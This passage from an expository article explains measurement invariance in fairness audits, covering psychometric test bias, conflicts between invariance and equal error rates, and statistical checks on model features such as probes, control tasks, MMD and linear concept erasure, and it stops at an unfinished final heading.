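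If job performance depends on ability in the same way in both groups, a single prediction line will therefore overestimate group b's performance. Studies of college admissions often find this pattern for minority groups with lower average scores, and some researchers have concluded that the tests favour those groups. Borsboom and colleagues object that an unbiased but imperfect test would produce the same pattern whenever average abilities differ. They add that comparing students with the same college grades can reverse the conclusion, because those from the minority group may have had lower test scores, which would look like bias against them. They accept that the overestimates may have other causes, such as stereotype threat, in which awareness of a negative stereotype harms performance.

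In the numerical example, an examiner could restore equal prediction by subtracting 2.5 points from every score in group b. A reported score of 100 in group b would then correspond to an original score of 102.5, for which the best estimate of ability is 100, the same as for a score of 100 in group a. But equally able people would now get different scores because of their group. Millsap made the same point about test items, noting that adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group can make predictions equal. This is a strong reason not to accept equal prediction as proof that a test measures people fairly.

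The case for ignoring group membership is weaker when the aim is an accurate estimate. The statistician Howard Wainer, whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, distinguished tests used as measurements from tests used as contests. A doctor diagnosing a disease may use everything known about the patient, including group averages. In a contest for a job, Wainer thought it improper to prefer one of two people with the same score because of their background. Borsboom and colleagues tend to agree, but they warn that if group membership is ignored, more of the people accepted from the lower-scoring group will turn out to be unsuitable, which could increase prejudice against that group.

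### Why equal measurement gives unequal error rates

Borsboom and colleagues asked whether a measurement-invariant test also makes mistakes at the same rate in each group. They call a procedure selection invariant if four rates are equal across groups: sensitivity (the share of suitable people it accepts), specificity (the share of unsuitable people it rejects), positive predictive value (the share of accepted people who are suitable), and negative predictive value (the share of rejected people who are unsuitable). Equal sensitivity and specificity amount to equalized odds, with suitability as the label. Several colleagues they consulted expected measurement invariance to guarantee that all four rates would be equal across groups.

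The counterexample needs only two trait levels. Everyone with θ above 0 is suitable. A person's score is θ plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and the test accepts everyone who scores above 0. In every group, someone with θ = 1 fails with probability 0.16 and someone with θ = 2 fails with probability 0.02.

| | Share with θ = 1 | Share with θ = 2 | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
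| Group a | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.05 |
| Group b | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.13 |

Everyone in the example is suitable, and people with the same ability have the same chance of passing. Yet the test wrongly rejects people from group b more than twice as often, because more of them are near the cutoff, where a little bad luck is enough to fail. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that is absent from every subgroup appears when the subgroups are combined.

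Borsboom and colleagues then proved more generally that when a trait is normally distributed in two groups with the same spread but different averages, the group with the higher average has higher sensitivity and positive predictive value, and the other group has higher specificity and negative predictive value. In their simulations, the groups' averages were one standard deviation apart and the test accepted the top 5% or 25% of all test takers. Sensitivity differed between groups by 5 to 10 percentage points, and positive predictive value differed by up to 20 points when the test was less reliable.

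More reliable tests reduce the problem, especially if they are more precise near the cutoff. However, a test's published reliability can be misleading. Applicants to the same university tend to have similar abilities because they choose where to apply, so a test that separates people well in the general population may separate these applicants poorly. Using a different cutoff for each group could also bring the error rates closer, but would give equally able people different chances of being selected.

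*Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrected two mistakes in the part of the proof that allows the groups to have different spreads. The original proof had reversed the inequalities for specificity and negative predictive value. It also seemed to make the direction of the differences depend on the ratio of each group's average to its standard deviation. The direction actually depends on how many standard deviations each group's average lies from the cutoff, and the two quantities matched only because the original paper set the cutoff at zero.

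They also showed that the conflict doesn't depend on the factor model. Their version assumes that the chance of acceptance rises with the trait and is the same for people with equal trait levels, whatever their group. It also assumes that the trait's distribution has the same log-concave shape in both groups, such as normal, uniform or exponential. If the groups differ in average but not in spread, the group with the higher average again has the higher positive predictive value, and its sensitivity is at least as high. The sensitivities can be equal only if the upper tail is exponential. An exponential tail has the same shape above any cutoff, so the suitable people in both groups are then equally likely to be near the cutoff.

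Heesen and Romeijn think that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, rediscovered a similar problem in 2017 without knowing the earlier work. But the results differ, because the 2017 papers rely on Bayes' theorem. If a risk score has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% in both groups, and the base rates are 60% and 30%, the positive predictive values must be 86% and 63%. A developer can therefore equalise sensitivity and specificity by letting the predictive values differ, or the reverse. Measurement invariance is a stronger requirement that doesn't allow this choice. If it holds, and the groups' average traits differ but their spreads don't, then sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values generally all differ between the groups.

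### What each invariance holds fixed

Measurement invariance can apply to a model's features as well as to a test score. Replacing the test score T with the features Z gives p(Z | θ, A) = p(Z | θ). This differs from the earlier statistical conditions only in that it compares people with the same θ.

| Condition on the features | Formula | People it compares across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement invariance | Z ⊥ A given θ | Those with the same trait |
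| Class-conditional invariance | Z ⊥ A given Y | Those with the same recorded label |
| Marginal invariance | Z ⊥ A | Everyone |

If the features are measurement invariant and the head receives nothing else, equally able applicants have the same chance of an interview in every group. The proof follows the same steps as the proof that marginal invariance guarantees demographic parity. The guarantee would also hold if the number of able applicants from each group changed, because p(Z | θ) doesn't depend on those numbers. Measurement invariance comes closer than the other two conditions to what most people mean by a fair test, but an auditor can't check it without a way to measure θ.

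To see when a label can replace the trait, suppose the features depend on a person's group and label only through θ. Then

P(Z | Y, A) = Σ P(Z | θ) P(θ | Y, A),

where the sum runs over all levels of the trait. Measurement invariance makes the first factor the same in every group. Class-conditional invariance follows if the second is too, meaning that people with the same label have the same mix of abilities in each group. This happens if the trait has only two levels and the label records them without error. Whether someone carries a particular gene might qualify, but "could do the job" covers a range of abilities.

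In the two-level example, the label "suitable" covers people with θ = 1 and θ = 2. The test is measurement invariant, but 95% of suitable people pass in group a and only 87% in group b. An auditor who saw only the labels would conclude that the test is biased against group b. Forcing the two rates to match would give equally able people different chances of passing. The same problem occurred in reverse with the label "sick", where features that matched across groups had different meanings because one group's patients were more severely ill.

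If the trait has the same distribution in both groups, measurement invariance implies marginal invariance, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose ability θ is spread evenly from −1 to 1 in both groups, and the feature equals θ in group a and −θ in group b. The feature then has the same distribution in both groups, but it ranks the members of group b in reverse order of ability.

A person's percentile within their group is another feature that passes the marginal test. If the original marks were fair, it fails measurement invariance, because people from different groups with equal marks get different percentiles. If the groups were equally able and the test had compressed group b's marks from a range of 0–100 to 0–80, the percentile would correct for this. Both cases would produce the same marks, so an auditor would need evidence from outside the test to tell them apart.

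### When the label is a poor measure of the trait

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argue that many harms from automated decisions arise because developers treat a recorded quantity as if it were the thing they care about. The developer of COMPAS defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrest records omit crimes the police never detect and include wrongful arrests, and both errors depend on how the police treat each group.

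Their other main example concerns US programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Several models selected patients by predicting the cost of their care, assuming that sicker people cost more. But equally sick people cost less if they have poor access to doctors. Ziad Obermeyer and co-workers found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, and that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs.

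Conditioning on such a label can hide the unfairness, as it did for the screener that copied past managers' records. A feature that reproduced each patient's cost exactly would be invariant given the cost label. But if one group had poorer access to doctors, the feature would be lower for that group at the same level of illness, so it would fail measurement invariance.

Even a label without such bias can mislead an auditor if it is noisy. Suppose managers' ratings are as reliable as the test in the earlier example, and the group averages are again 100 and 90. By Kelley's formula, people rated 100 have an average ability of 100 in group a and 98 in group b. A feature that measures ability perfectly would then differ on average between equally rated people from the two groups, so it would fail class-conditional invariance even though it measures ability the same way in both.

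Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking a label against other evidence before using it. Developers can ask whether it agrees with established measures of the same thing, whether it varies between groups in ways the trait shouldn't, and whether it predicts outcomes the trait ought to affect. Researchers found the problem in the care programmes by comparing predicted costs with health records. The comparison has to use an independent measure, because a risk score based on arrests would probably agree well with another score based on arrests, just as test items that share a bias agree with one another.

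### From test items to network features

Fairness researchers cannot directly apply multi-group factor analysis to a network's features. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, rule this out because the methods are specific to statistical models such as confirmatory factor analysis. Instead, they measure how much a network's internal values change when someone rotates, moves or resizes an image.

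One obstacle is that a network usually has no specified trait to measure. A psychologist starts with a trait, such as extraversion, and writes questions about it, whereas the developer of a résumé screener starts with past hiring decisions, and the network learns whatever features help predict them. Some of those features may reflect skill, and others a former manager's preference for certain hobbies. Without a definition of the trait θ, researchers can't say which differences between groups count as bias.

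Features also lack fixed meanings. A network's seventh feature may represent something else after retraining, whereas the seventh question on a test is the same for everyone. A developer can also replace two features with their sum and difference and adjust the next layer to compensate, which changes each feature's relation to the trait without changing any output. A loading that differs between groups is therefore much harder to interpret for a feature than for a question that someone can read and rewrite.

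Psychologists have responded by applying the idea mainly to the model's final score. Tay, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)*, consider models that infer traits such as personality from text or video. They replace the unobserved trait with the "ground truth", the questionnaire score or human rating that the model learned to predict. They define a model as biased if people with the same ground truth get different predictions depending on their group, or if its predictions are less accurate for one group. The first condition is close to class-conditional invariance of the model's output, but with a graded score instead of a yes-or-no label.

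Tay and colleagues trace possible bias through each stage that leads to the prediction. The questionnaire may fail measurement invariance, which researchers can check with the usual factor analysis. People from different groups who have the same personality may behave differently online, or smile more or less in an interview. Software may turn the same behaviour into different features, for instance if it misreads a dialect or a slow internet connection degrades the video. To separate these stages, Tay and colleagues suggest matching the groups on the ground truth, then comparing the behaviour that human observers record, and then comparing the computed features.

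This gives a practical rule for deciding which features to remove. Suppose men and women have the same ground-truth scores for dominance, but a model gives men higher scores because they have deeper voices. Tay and colleagues would then consider dropping vocal pitch, but they would keep a feature that reveals a real difference between the groups. Marginal invariance would require developers to remove both features.

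Tay and colleagues' definition of bias conflicts with calibration, for much the same reason that equal measurement conflicts with equal prediction. Suppose two groups have average interview ratings of 5 and 4, and a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the ratings within each group. If the model can detect group membership and is calibrated in both groups, its predictions will be strongly pulled towards each group's average. With normally distributed scores, people rated 5 will get an average prediction of 5 in the first group and about 4.2 in the second. The model is biased by this definition because it used group to predict as accurately as possible. Tay and colleagues suggest training on samples in which the groups have the same distribution of ground-truth scores, so that group no longer helps predict the scores. The model may then be miscalibrated for a population in which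 the groups differ.

Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) tried this kind of analysis on automated video interviews in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness*. They recorded 511 college students answering six questions for a hypothetical job. At least three trained observers rated each student's personality, intelligence and suitability for hiring. They then trained a model to predict the average ratings from about 7,900 features of the students' words, voices, faces and movements. Gender was not one of the features, but many, such as vocal pitch, carried information about it.

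For suitability, the correlation between predictions and ratings was almost the same for women (0.43) and men (0.44). But women's average rating was 0.11 standard deviations higher than men's, while the model's average prediction for women was 0.37 standard deviations higher. For extraversion, the gap was 0.09 in the ratings and 0.49 in the predictions. A model can therefore be equally accurate for two groups and still exaggerate the difference between them.

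This growth may be partly an effect of scale. Booth and colleagues note that the predictions covered a narrower range than the ratings, which makes any gap larger in standard deviations. The predictions of a calibrated model that could detect gender would vary only 0.43 times as much as the ratings, which alone would increase a gap of 0.11 to about 0.26. The observed gap was larger, at 0.37.

The exaggeration also affected a simulated hiring decision. Taking the top 10% by human rating would have selected 10% of both the women and the men. Taking the top 10% by prediction selected 11% of the women and 8% of the men, a ratio of about 0.7, which violates the 80 percent rule. The sample had about 190 men, however, so the drop from 10% to 8% is only about four people. The observers' ratings could also have been biased, and comparing predictions with ratings can't reveal that.

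More recent work has extended the psychometric tools. In 2025, Suk and Lyu proposed a causal form of differential item functioning, based on how an item's behaviour would change if people belonged to a different group. This brings the psychological definition closer to counterfactual invariance and shares its difficulty of specifying what else about a person would change along with their group. Also in 2025, Maeda and Lu tried to use language models to predict which test items would function differently across groups. Both projects concern items on human tests, so they don't provide the missing trait or stable meanings for a network's features.

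### Language models as test-takers

Researchers also use the term "measurement invariance" when they give personality or intelligence tests to language models. There, it means that a test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that testing models this way reverses the roles in fairness research, where the model is the measuring instrument and people are its subjects.

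They argue that similar scores are poor evidence of a similar personality. Many questionnaires reverse-score some questions, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" and disagreeing with "I am quiet" both count towards extraversion. On a five-point scale, a model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary questions and 2 on the reversed ones, which averages to 3 if there are equal numbers of each. Human averages across the five main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample, so the model would score much like a human without having any personality.

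Sühr and colleagues want researchers to compare the factor loadings of models' and people's answers before interpreting language models' scores on human personality tests. If the loadings differ, the test doesn't measure the same trait in models and people. This comparison doesn't measure race or gender bias in how a model treats people, because a model could rate equally able men and women the same or differently whether or not its loadings match people's.

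## Statistical checks on a model's features

Without a measure of the trait, an auditor can still check marginal invariance using only the model's features and each person's group. Adding the recorded labels lets the auditor check class-conditional invariance too. The usual tool is a probe, a classifier trained to predict group from the features. If the probe can't predict group for new people, the features may be invariant, or the probe may be too weak or the sample too small. Researchers have several times mistaken a weak check for proof that group information was gone.

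### Choosing the features and splitting the data

Suppose an auditor has 2,000 résumés and a language model that scores them. The model divides each résumé into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called features, for each token. The auditor has to choose which layer and token position to test. If the model computes the score from the last layer's features at the last token, those are the natural choice, because the scoring head receives nothing else. Averaging a layer's features over all tokens is better for finding cues that could be anywhere in the résumé.

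Passing an invariance check at one position in a middle layer guarantees little about the output. Later layers combine features from many positions, so gender information from a first name's token can still affect the score even if the last token's features don't yet contain it.

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) compared probes at every layer of two small models, GPT-2 Small and BERT, using sentences, 30% of which mentioned a person's gender, race, religion or age. The last layer never gave the best probe, and the best layer's AUC was 0.009 to 0.06 higher. In five of the eight combinations of model and attribute, the best layer was the first or second. An auditor who tries every layer and reports the highest AUC will sometimes report a pattern that is due to chance. It is safer to choose the layer on one part of the data and measure the AUC on another.

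The auditor then splits the résumés into a training set and a held-out set. All records from one person must go in the same set, or the probe can recognise individuals instead of learning about their group. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed this rule with chest X-rays by splitting the data by patient. Sentences made from the same template should also stay together, so if "The man works as a nurse" is in the training set, "The woman works as a nurse" should be there too. When Hai and Li ignored this rule, the AUC rose by at most 0.011, but they had used every template with both groups. Ordinary text isn't balanced this way, so the error could be larger there.

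### Training the probes

Logistic regression is the usual first probe. It computes a weighted sum of the features, so it can find only differences that lie along a straight line in the space of features. The auditor should also try nonlinear probes, such as a small neural network or a support vector machine with a curved boundary.

Flexible probes need more data, however. Hai and Li compared logistic regression, support vector machine and neural network probes in 72 settings, most with 300 sentences. The neural network's AUC was typically 0.015 below that of logistic regression, and the support vector machine's was 0.068 below. An auditor who trains only a flexible probe on a small sample may therefore miss information that a simple one would find.

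A probe's AUC on held-out data needs an interval. If the features contain no group information, the AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √[(n_a + n_b + 1) / (12 n_a n_b)],

where n_a and n_b are the numbers of held-out people in each group. With 100 people in each, σ₀ is 0.041, so 95% of useless probes would score between 0.42 and 0.58. With 1,000 in each, the range shrinks to 0.475–0.525. An AUC of 0.56 is therefore unremarkable in the smaller sample and strong evidence in the larger one. To put an interval around the observed AUC, the auditor can repeatedly draw people at random from the held-out set, with replacement, and recalculate it.

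Many auditors use cross-validation instead, in which each part of the data is held out in turn. This uses the data more fully but makes the formula underestimate the standard deviation. In simulations where the features were pure noise, Hai and Li found that the true standard deviation was 1.2 to 1.3 times σ₀. They also found that repeating the split five times and treating the results as five independent tests gave false alarms in 22% to 37% of cases, instead of the intended 5%.

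### Testing within each label class

Good features for predicting the label will also predict group whenever base rates differ. He and colleagues calculated how well someone could guess group from the label alone:

AUC = ½ + ½ |P(Y = 1 | A = a) − P(Y = 1 | A = b)|.

For the 24 job applicants, whose base rates were 2/3 and 1/3, this gives 0.67. An AUC of 0.67 on all the applicants might therefore reflect only who could do the job.

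The auditor repeats the test separately among people with the same label. The table shows the AUC of the best guess of an applicant's group from each screener's one-number representation, calculated as if the 24 applicants were the whole population.

| Screener | All applicants | Those who could do the job | Those who could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-share | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Equal-error | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
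| One-bar | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

He and colleagues proved that if features reveal nothing about group beyond what the label reveals, no probe can exceed the label-only AUC. A probe on the one-bar screener's features exceeds it, so those features must contain more information about group, and the last column shows where. A low overall AUC does not prove that features lack this extra information. The equal-share screener scores 0.50 on all applicants, but its features encode group within both label classes.

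He and colleagues combine the AUCs from the label classes into one average, weighting each class by the number of pairs with one person from each group. The one-bar screener has 8 × 4 = 32 such pairs in one class and 4 × 8 = 32 in the other, so the classes get equal weight and the average is 0.59. They also advise reporting the AUC for each class, since an average can hide a class in which the probe does well.

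### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the features of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn this control task only by memorising which part of speech each word had been given.

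A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with meaningless labels. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's high score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo's features, because it did almost as well on the control. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network.

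The equivalent control in a fairness audit is to assign each person a random group label and use it for all of that person's records. If a probe can predict these random labels on held-out data, the same people or templates probably appear in both the training and held-out data.

Another control tests whether the probe is only detecting something correlated with group membership, such as occupation. The auditor shuffles the group labels among applicants for the same job and trains a new probe on the shuffled labels. Shuffling doesn't change the share of women in each job, so the new probe can still do well by recognising the job. If the original probe does much better than the new one, the features reveal more about gender than the job does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this kind of shuffle to separate what a probe learned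 about a reasoning step from the step's position in the chain.

Low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task, although other experiments had suggested it was the most selective probe in the study. The control score may have been high because the features themselves contain what a probe needs for the control task, such as each word's identity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, accordingly treats high selectivity as evidence that the features encode a property and low selectivity as inconclusive.

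### Comparing whole distributions

A two-sample test compares the two groups' distributions of features without training a classifier. One widely used measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Arthur Gretton and co-workers made the basis of a test in 2012. It needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two people's features are. A common choice is

k(z, w) = exp(−‖z − w‖² / 2σ²),

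which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(z, w)],

where z and z′ are the features of two random people from group a, and w and w′ those of two random people from group b. The first two terms measure similarity within the groups, and the last measures similarity between them. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, which is marginal invariance.

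In the earlier example, half of group a has Z = −1, the other half has Z = 1, and everyone in group b has Z = 0. Logistic regression found no difference between the groups. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.57 within group a, 1 within group b and 0.61 between them, so MMD² is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35. If the kernel were the product of z and w, MMD² would be the squared difference between the groups' averages, which is zero here.

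The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) calculated from a sample is rarely exactly zero, even when the groups' features have the same distribution. The auditor therefore shuffles the group labels and recalculates the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the test rejects marginal invariance at the 5% level. To test class-conditional invariance, the auditor shuffles group labels only among people with the same class label.

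The result depends on the kernel width, σ. If σ is very large, the test mostly compares averages, and if it is very small, almost everyone looks different from everyone else. Auditors often set σ to the median distance between pairs of people in the sample.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) covers every kind of difference between distributions, but unlike the balanced accuracy of the best possible probe, its value doesn't directly limit how large the gap in interview rates can be.

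### Changing a cue and measuring the features

An auditor checks counterfactual invariance with matched pairs. The auditor changes the name on a résumé, runs the model on both versions and measures the distance between the two sets of features.

The paired prompts need checking first, because any distance between their features could come from other differences in wording. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 9,450 prompts that were supposed to differ only in a person's race, gender and age. Grouping them by gender and age gave 1,890 sets of five, with one prompt for each race. In 91% of the sets, the prompts still differed after the race term was removed and "a" and "an" were corrected.

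Even when two résumés differ only in the applicant's name, the model's features almost never stay exactly the same, because the name is part of the input. The auditor therefore needs a baseline, such as how far the features move when one typical woman's name replaces another. Replacing "Emily" with "Greg" may move the features no further than replacing "Emily" with "Anne" but still move them more consistently, so the auditor should also check whether changes of gender move the features in the same direction across many résumés.

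Raw similarity scores can be especially misleading because features often share a large common component. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction, but they point in opposite directions once their average, (10, 0), is subtracted. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a language model's features for 26 combinations of race and religion all had pairwise similarities above 0.91, but a shared component could produce such scores even if the features were not close to invariant.

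Quiroga and colleagues build the yardstick into the measure. For one internal value of a network, they make a table with a row for each input and a column for each version of it. They worked with images, but an auditor could use résumés as rows and names as columns:

| | Man's name | Woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Résumé 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Résumé 3 | 8 | 10 |

The variance within each row, which measures the effect of the name, is 2. The variance within each column, which measures how much résumés differ apart from the name, is 9. Quiroga and colleagues call the ratio of the two, 2/9 or 0.22, the normalized variance. A ratio of 0 means exact invariance. Quiroga and colleagues describe a ratio below 1 as approximately invariant, since the change has less effect than ordinary differences between inputs.

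That standard is too loose for a fairness audit. In this table, the woman's version has the higher value in six of the nine possible man-woman pairs, so this value alone gives an AUC of 0.67. A network has thousands of such values, and a probe can combine them. Normalized variance is more useful for finding which layers and values respond most to a name.

Quiroga and colleagues also offer two alternatives. One replaces variances with average distances between pairs of values, which works better when the values form several clusters. The other, analysis of variance, tests whether the column averages are equal, so it would miss a name change that raises a value on half of the résumés and lowers it by the same amount on the rest.

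### Erasing linear information

Concept erasure changes a model's features so that linear probes can no longer predict race or gender from them. Researchers use it to change a model's behavior, but the mathematics behind it also shows what it means when a linear probe fails to predict group.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced an early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then removes the features' component along the direction the classifier used. A new classifier can usually predict gender from another direction, so the method repeats these steps until linear classifiers fail. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing only the direction between the two groups' averages worked about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the other information in the features less.

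*LEACE* (2023) proved that a linear predictor of a person's group can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average features. The result covers any convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises. Replacing everyone's score with their group's average score never increases such a loss, on average. A linear score's group average depends only on the group's average features, so if those are equal, everyone ends up with the same score.

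The method itself, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible:

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − E[z]).

W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P picks out the part correlated with group. W⁺ reverses the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original features.

Equal averages are a much weaker condition than equal distributions. Suppose two features are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) in group a, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in group b, with each pair equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear probe detects no difference between them. But the product of the two features is 1 for everyone in group a and −1 for everyone in group b, and a small neural network can learn to predict the group from it. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses neural networks instead of linear classifiers in the erasure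 step to try to remove such information.

Even a linear head can produce unequal decisions after perfect linear erasure. In the example where Z is −1 or 1 in group a and 0 in group b, both groups have the same average Z, but a head with an interview threshold of Z > 0.5 selects half of group a and nobody from group b.

The way auditors test erased features can add to the false reassurance. A fully trained linear probe must score exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as He and colleagues point out. That score follows from the algebra, so it is not evidence about new people.

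They also found that group information can survive within label classes. In the X-ray data, the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, a probe on all patients did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The same happened with photographs of celebrities in all four vision models tested. He and colleagues proved that when the label and the attribute are associated, features cannot have equal averages across groups both overall and within each label class unless they lose all linear information about the label. This is the conflict between marginal and class-conditional invariance, applied to averages.

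### A history of false passes

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets for simple tasks, such as predicting whether a tweet had contained a happy or a sad emoji. They trained a second network, called an adversary, to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the first network's features, and trained the first network to make those predictions fail. The race labels were estimates based on location and language. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time.

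On the emoji task, the features still held information about race after the adversary's accuracy had fallen to 49.0%, a score that suggested the information was gone. Elazar and Goldberg froze the features and trained a new classifier of the same design as the adversary. It reached 56.0% on the same data and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. On a task about whether tweets mentioned other users, a new classifier reached 63.1%. A plausible explanation is that the adversary had to keep adapting to features that changed throughout training, while the new classifier could learn from fixed ones. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and teams of up to five adversaries sometimes reduced the leak but did not reliably eliminate it. Elazar and Goldberg advised researchers never to trust the adversary's score and to train a separate classifier, preferably on unseen data.

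Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found a similar problem in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Two well-known methods had reduced gender bias as measured by how far a word such as "nurse" lay along the direction from "she" to "he". Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 most gendered words and used an algorithm to sort the debiased versions into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender association 92.5% of the time for the first method and 85.6% for the second. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words, and it predicted the original association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second. The methods had changed each word's position relative to "he" and "she", but "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

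In both studies, the method scored well on the same measure it was designed to reduce. Cerrato and colleagues therefore searched for group information in supposedly fair features using automated machine learning, software that tries many types of classifier and settings. They tested eight methods on six datasets at 11 strengths of the fairness penalty, and ran the software about 110,000 times.

Four methods added random noise or rounded their features coarsely, and at high strengths the software did no better than chance on them. On the other four, which included the adversarial approach and the original 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues, it stayed well above chance at many or all strengths. This fits Cerrato and colleagues' theorem on information loss, though a version of the adversarial method with ReLU, which the theorem doesn't cover, also leaked information.

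Some of the models whose features leaked group membership made decisions that looked fair. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when group and label are correlated, a head that predicts the label badly will treat the groups more equally.

### How much data a null result needs

A probe can also fail because few of the inputs contain a cue. Hai and Li worked out how much this matters for explicit markers such as "man" and "woman". In their model, a share α of the inputs contains a marker. The features of these inputs form one bell-shaped cluster for each group, with centres s standard deviations apart after allowing for correlations. The other inputs form a cluster halfway between and reveal nothing about group. The highest AUC that any probe can reach is then

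AUC_max = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x.

The formula follows from picking one random input from each group. Both inputs contain a marker with probability α², and the probe can then use the full distance s to tell them apart. Exactly one contains a marker with probability 2α(1 − α), which leaves a distance of s/2. Otherwise neither contains a marker, and the probe performs at chance.

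For s = 8, the two values of Φ are about 1 and 0.998. The best AUC is about 1.0 if every input contains a marker, 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.245 = 0.75 if 30% of inputs do, and 0.55 if 5% do. The model is the same in all three cases, so getting an AUC of 0.55 on one dataset and 1.0 on another does not necessarily mean that the model has changed.

An audit can reliably detect the information only if the best AUC is far enough above 0.5:

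AUC_max − ½ ≥ (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ) σ₀.

Here δ is the accepted rate of false alarms, γ is the accepted chance of missing a real effect, and each z is the matching point on the normal curve. For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the sum of the two is 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49. With n held-out inputs divided equally between the groups, σ₀ is about 1/√(3n), so

n ≥ 2.49² / [3 (AUC_max − ½)²].

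If 5% of inputs contain a marker, AUC_max − ½ is 0.0485 and the auditor needs about 875 held-out inputs. For cross-validation, Hai and Li recommend multiplying σ₀ by 1.4, which nearly doubles the number of inputs needed.

| Share of inputs with a marker | Best AUC at s = 8 | Held-out inputs needed | Inputs needed with cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | 32 | 63 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 230 | 450 |
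| 5% | 0.55 | 875 | 1,700 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 21,000 | 41,000 |

These numbers are minimums because they apply to an auditor who already has the best possible probe. In simulations, Hai and Li's trained probes needed markers in 2 to 2.5 times as many inputs as the theoretical minimum.

Hai and Li also give a shortcut formula for the smallest share that an audit can detect, α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ) / (s√n). It applies only when the signal is weak. At a separation of 8 and a share of 5%, it gives about 160 inputs, less than a fifth of the number needed.

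Hai and Li tested the AUC formula on six models (BERT, Qwen2.5-7B and four sizes of GPT-2), with markers for gender, race, religion and age. For each of the 24 combinations of model and attribute, they measured s on sentences that all contained markers, then predicted the AUC for nine values of α. The average error was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst. At α = 30%, the observed AUCs were between 0.67 and 0.73, below the predicted value of about 0.755. Hai and Li attribute the shortfall to training on only 300 sentences.

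The close fit is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears, because it mostly confirms the arithmetic of mixing informative sentences with uninformative ones. Hai and Li chose α themselves and gave the unmarked sentences random group labels. The measured separations (s) were also all between 8 and 40, and the formula barely depends on s above about 6.6. Separations were about half as large when a language model rewrote the sentences in more natural words. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, s fell from 8.3 to 2.8, which would increase the held-out inputs needed for an audit with 5% marked inputs from 875 to about 1,850.

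For résumés, the hardest assumption to accept is that unmarked text reveals nothing about group, because résumés are full of weak cues. The assumption failed even for Hai and Li's own sentences. A probe they trained on sentences with gender markers separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations in unmarked sentences, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. A probe can therefore exceed the supposed maximum if women in a dataset more often have female-dominated jobs. The sample sizes are a reasonable guide for explicit markers, but not for everything in a résumé that might reveal gender.

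### What an auditor can write

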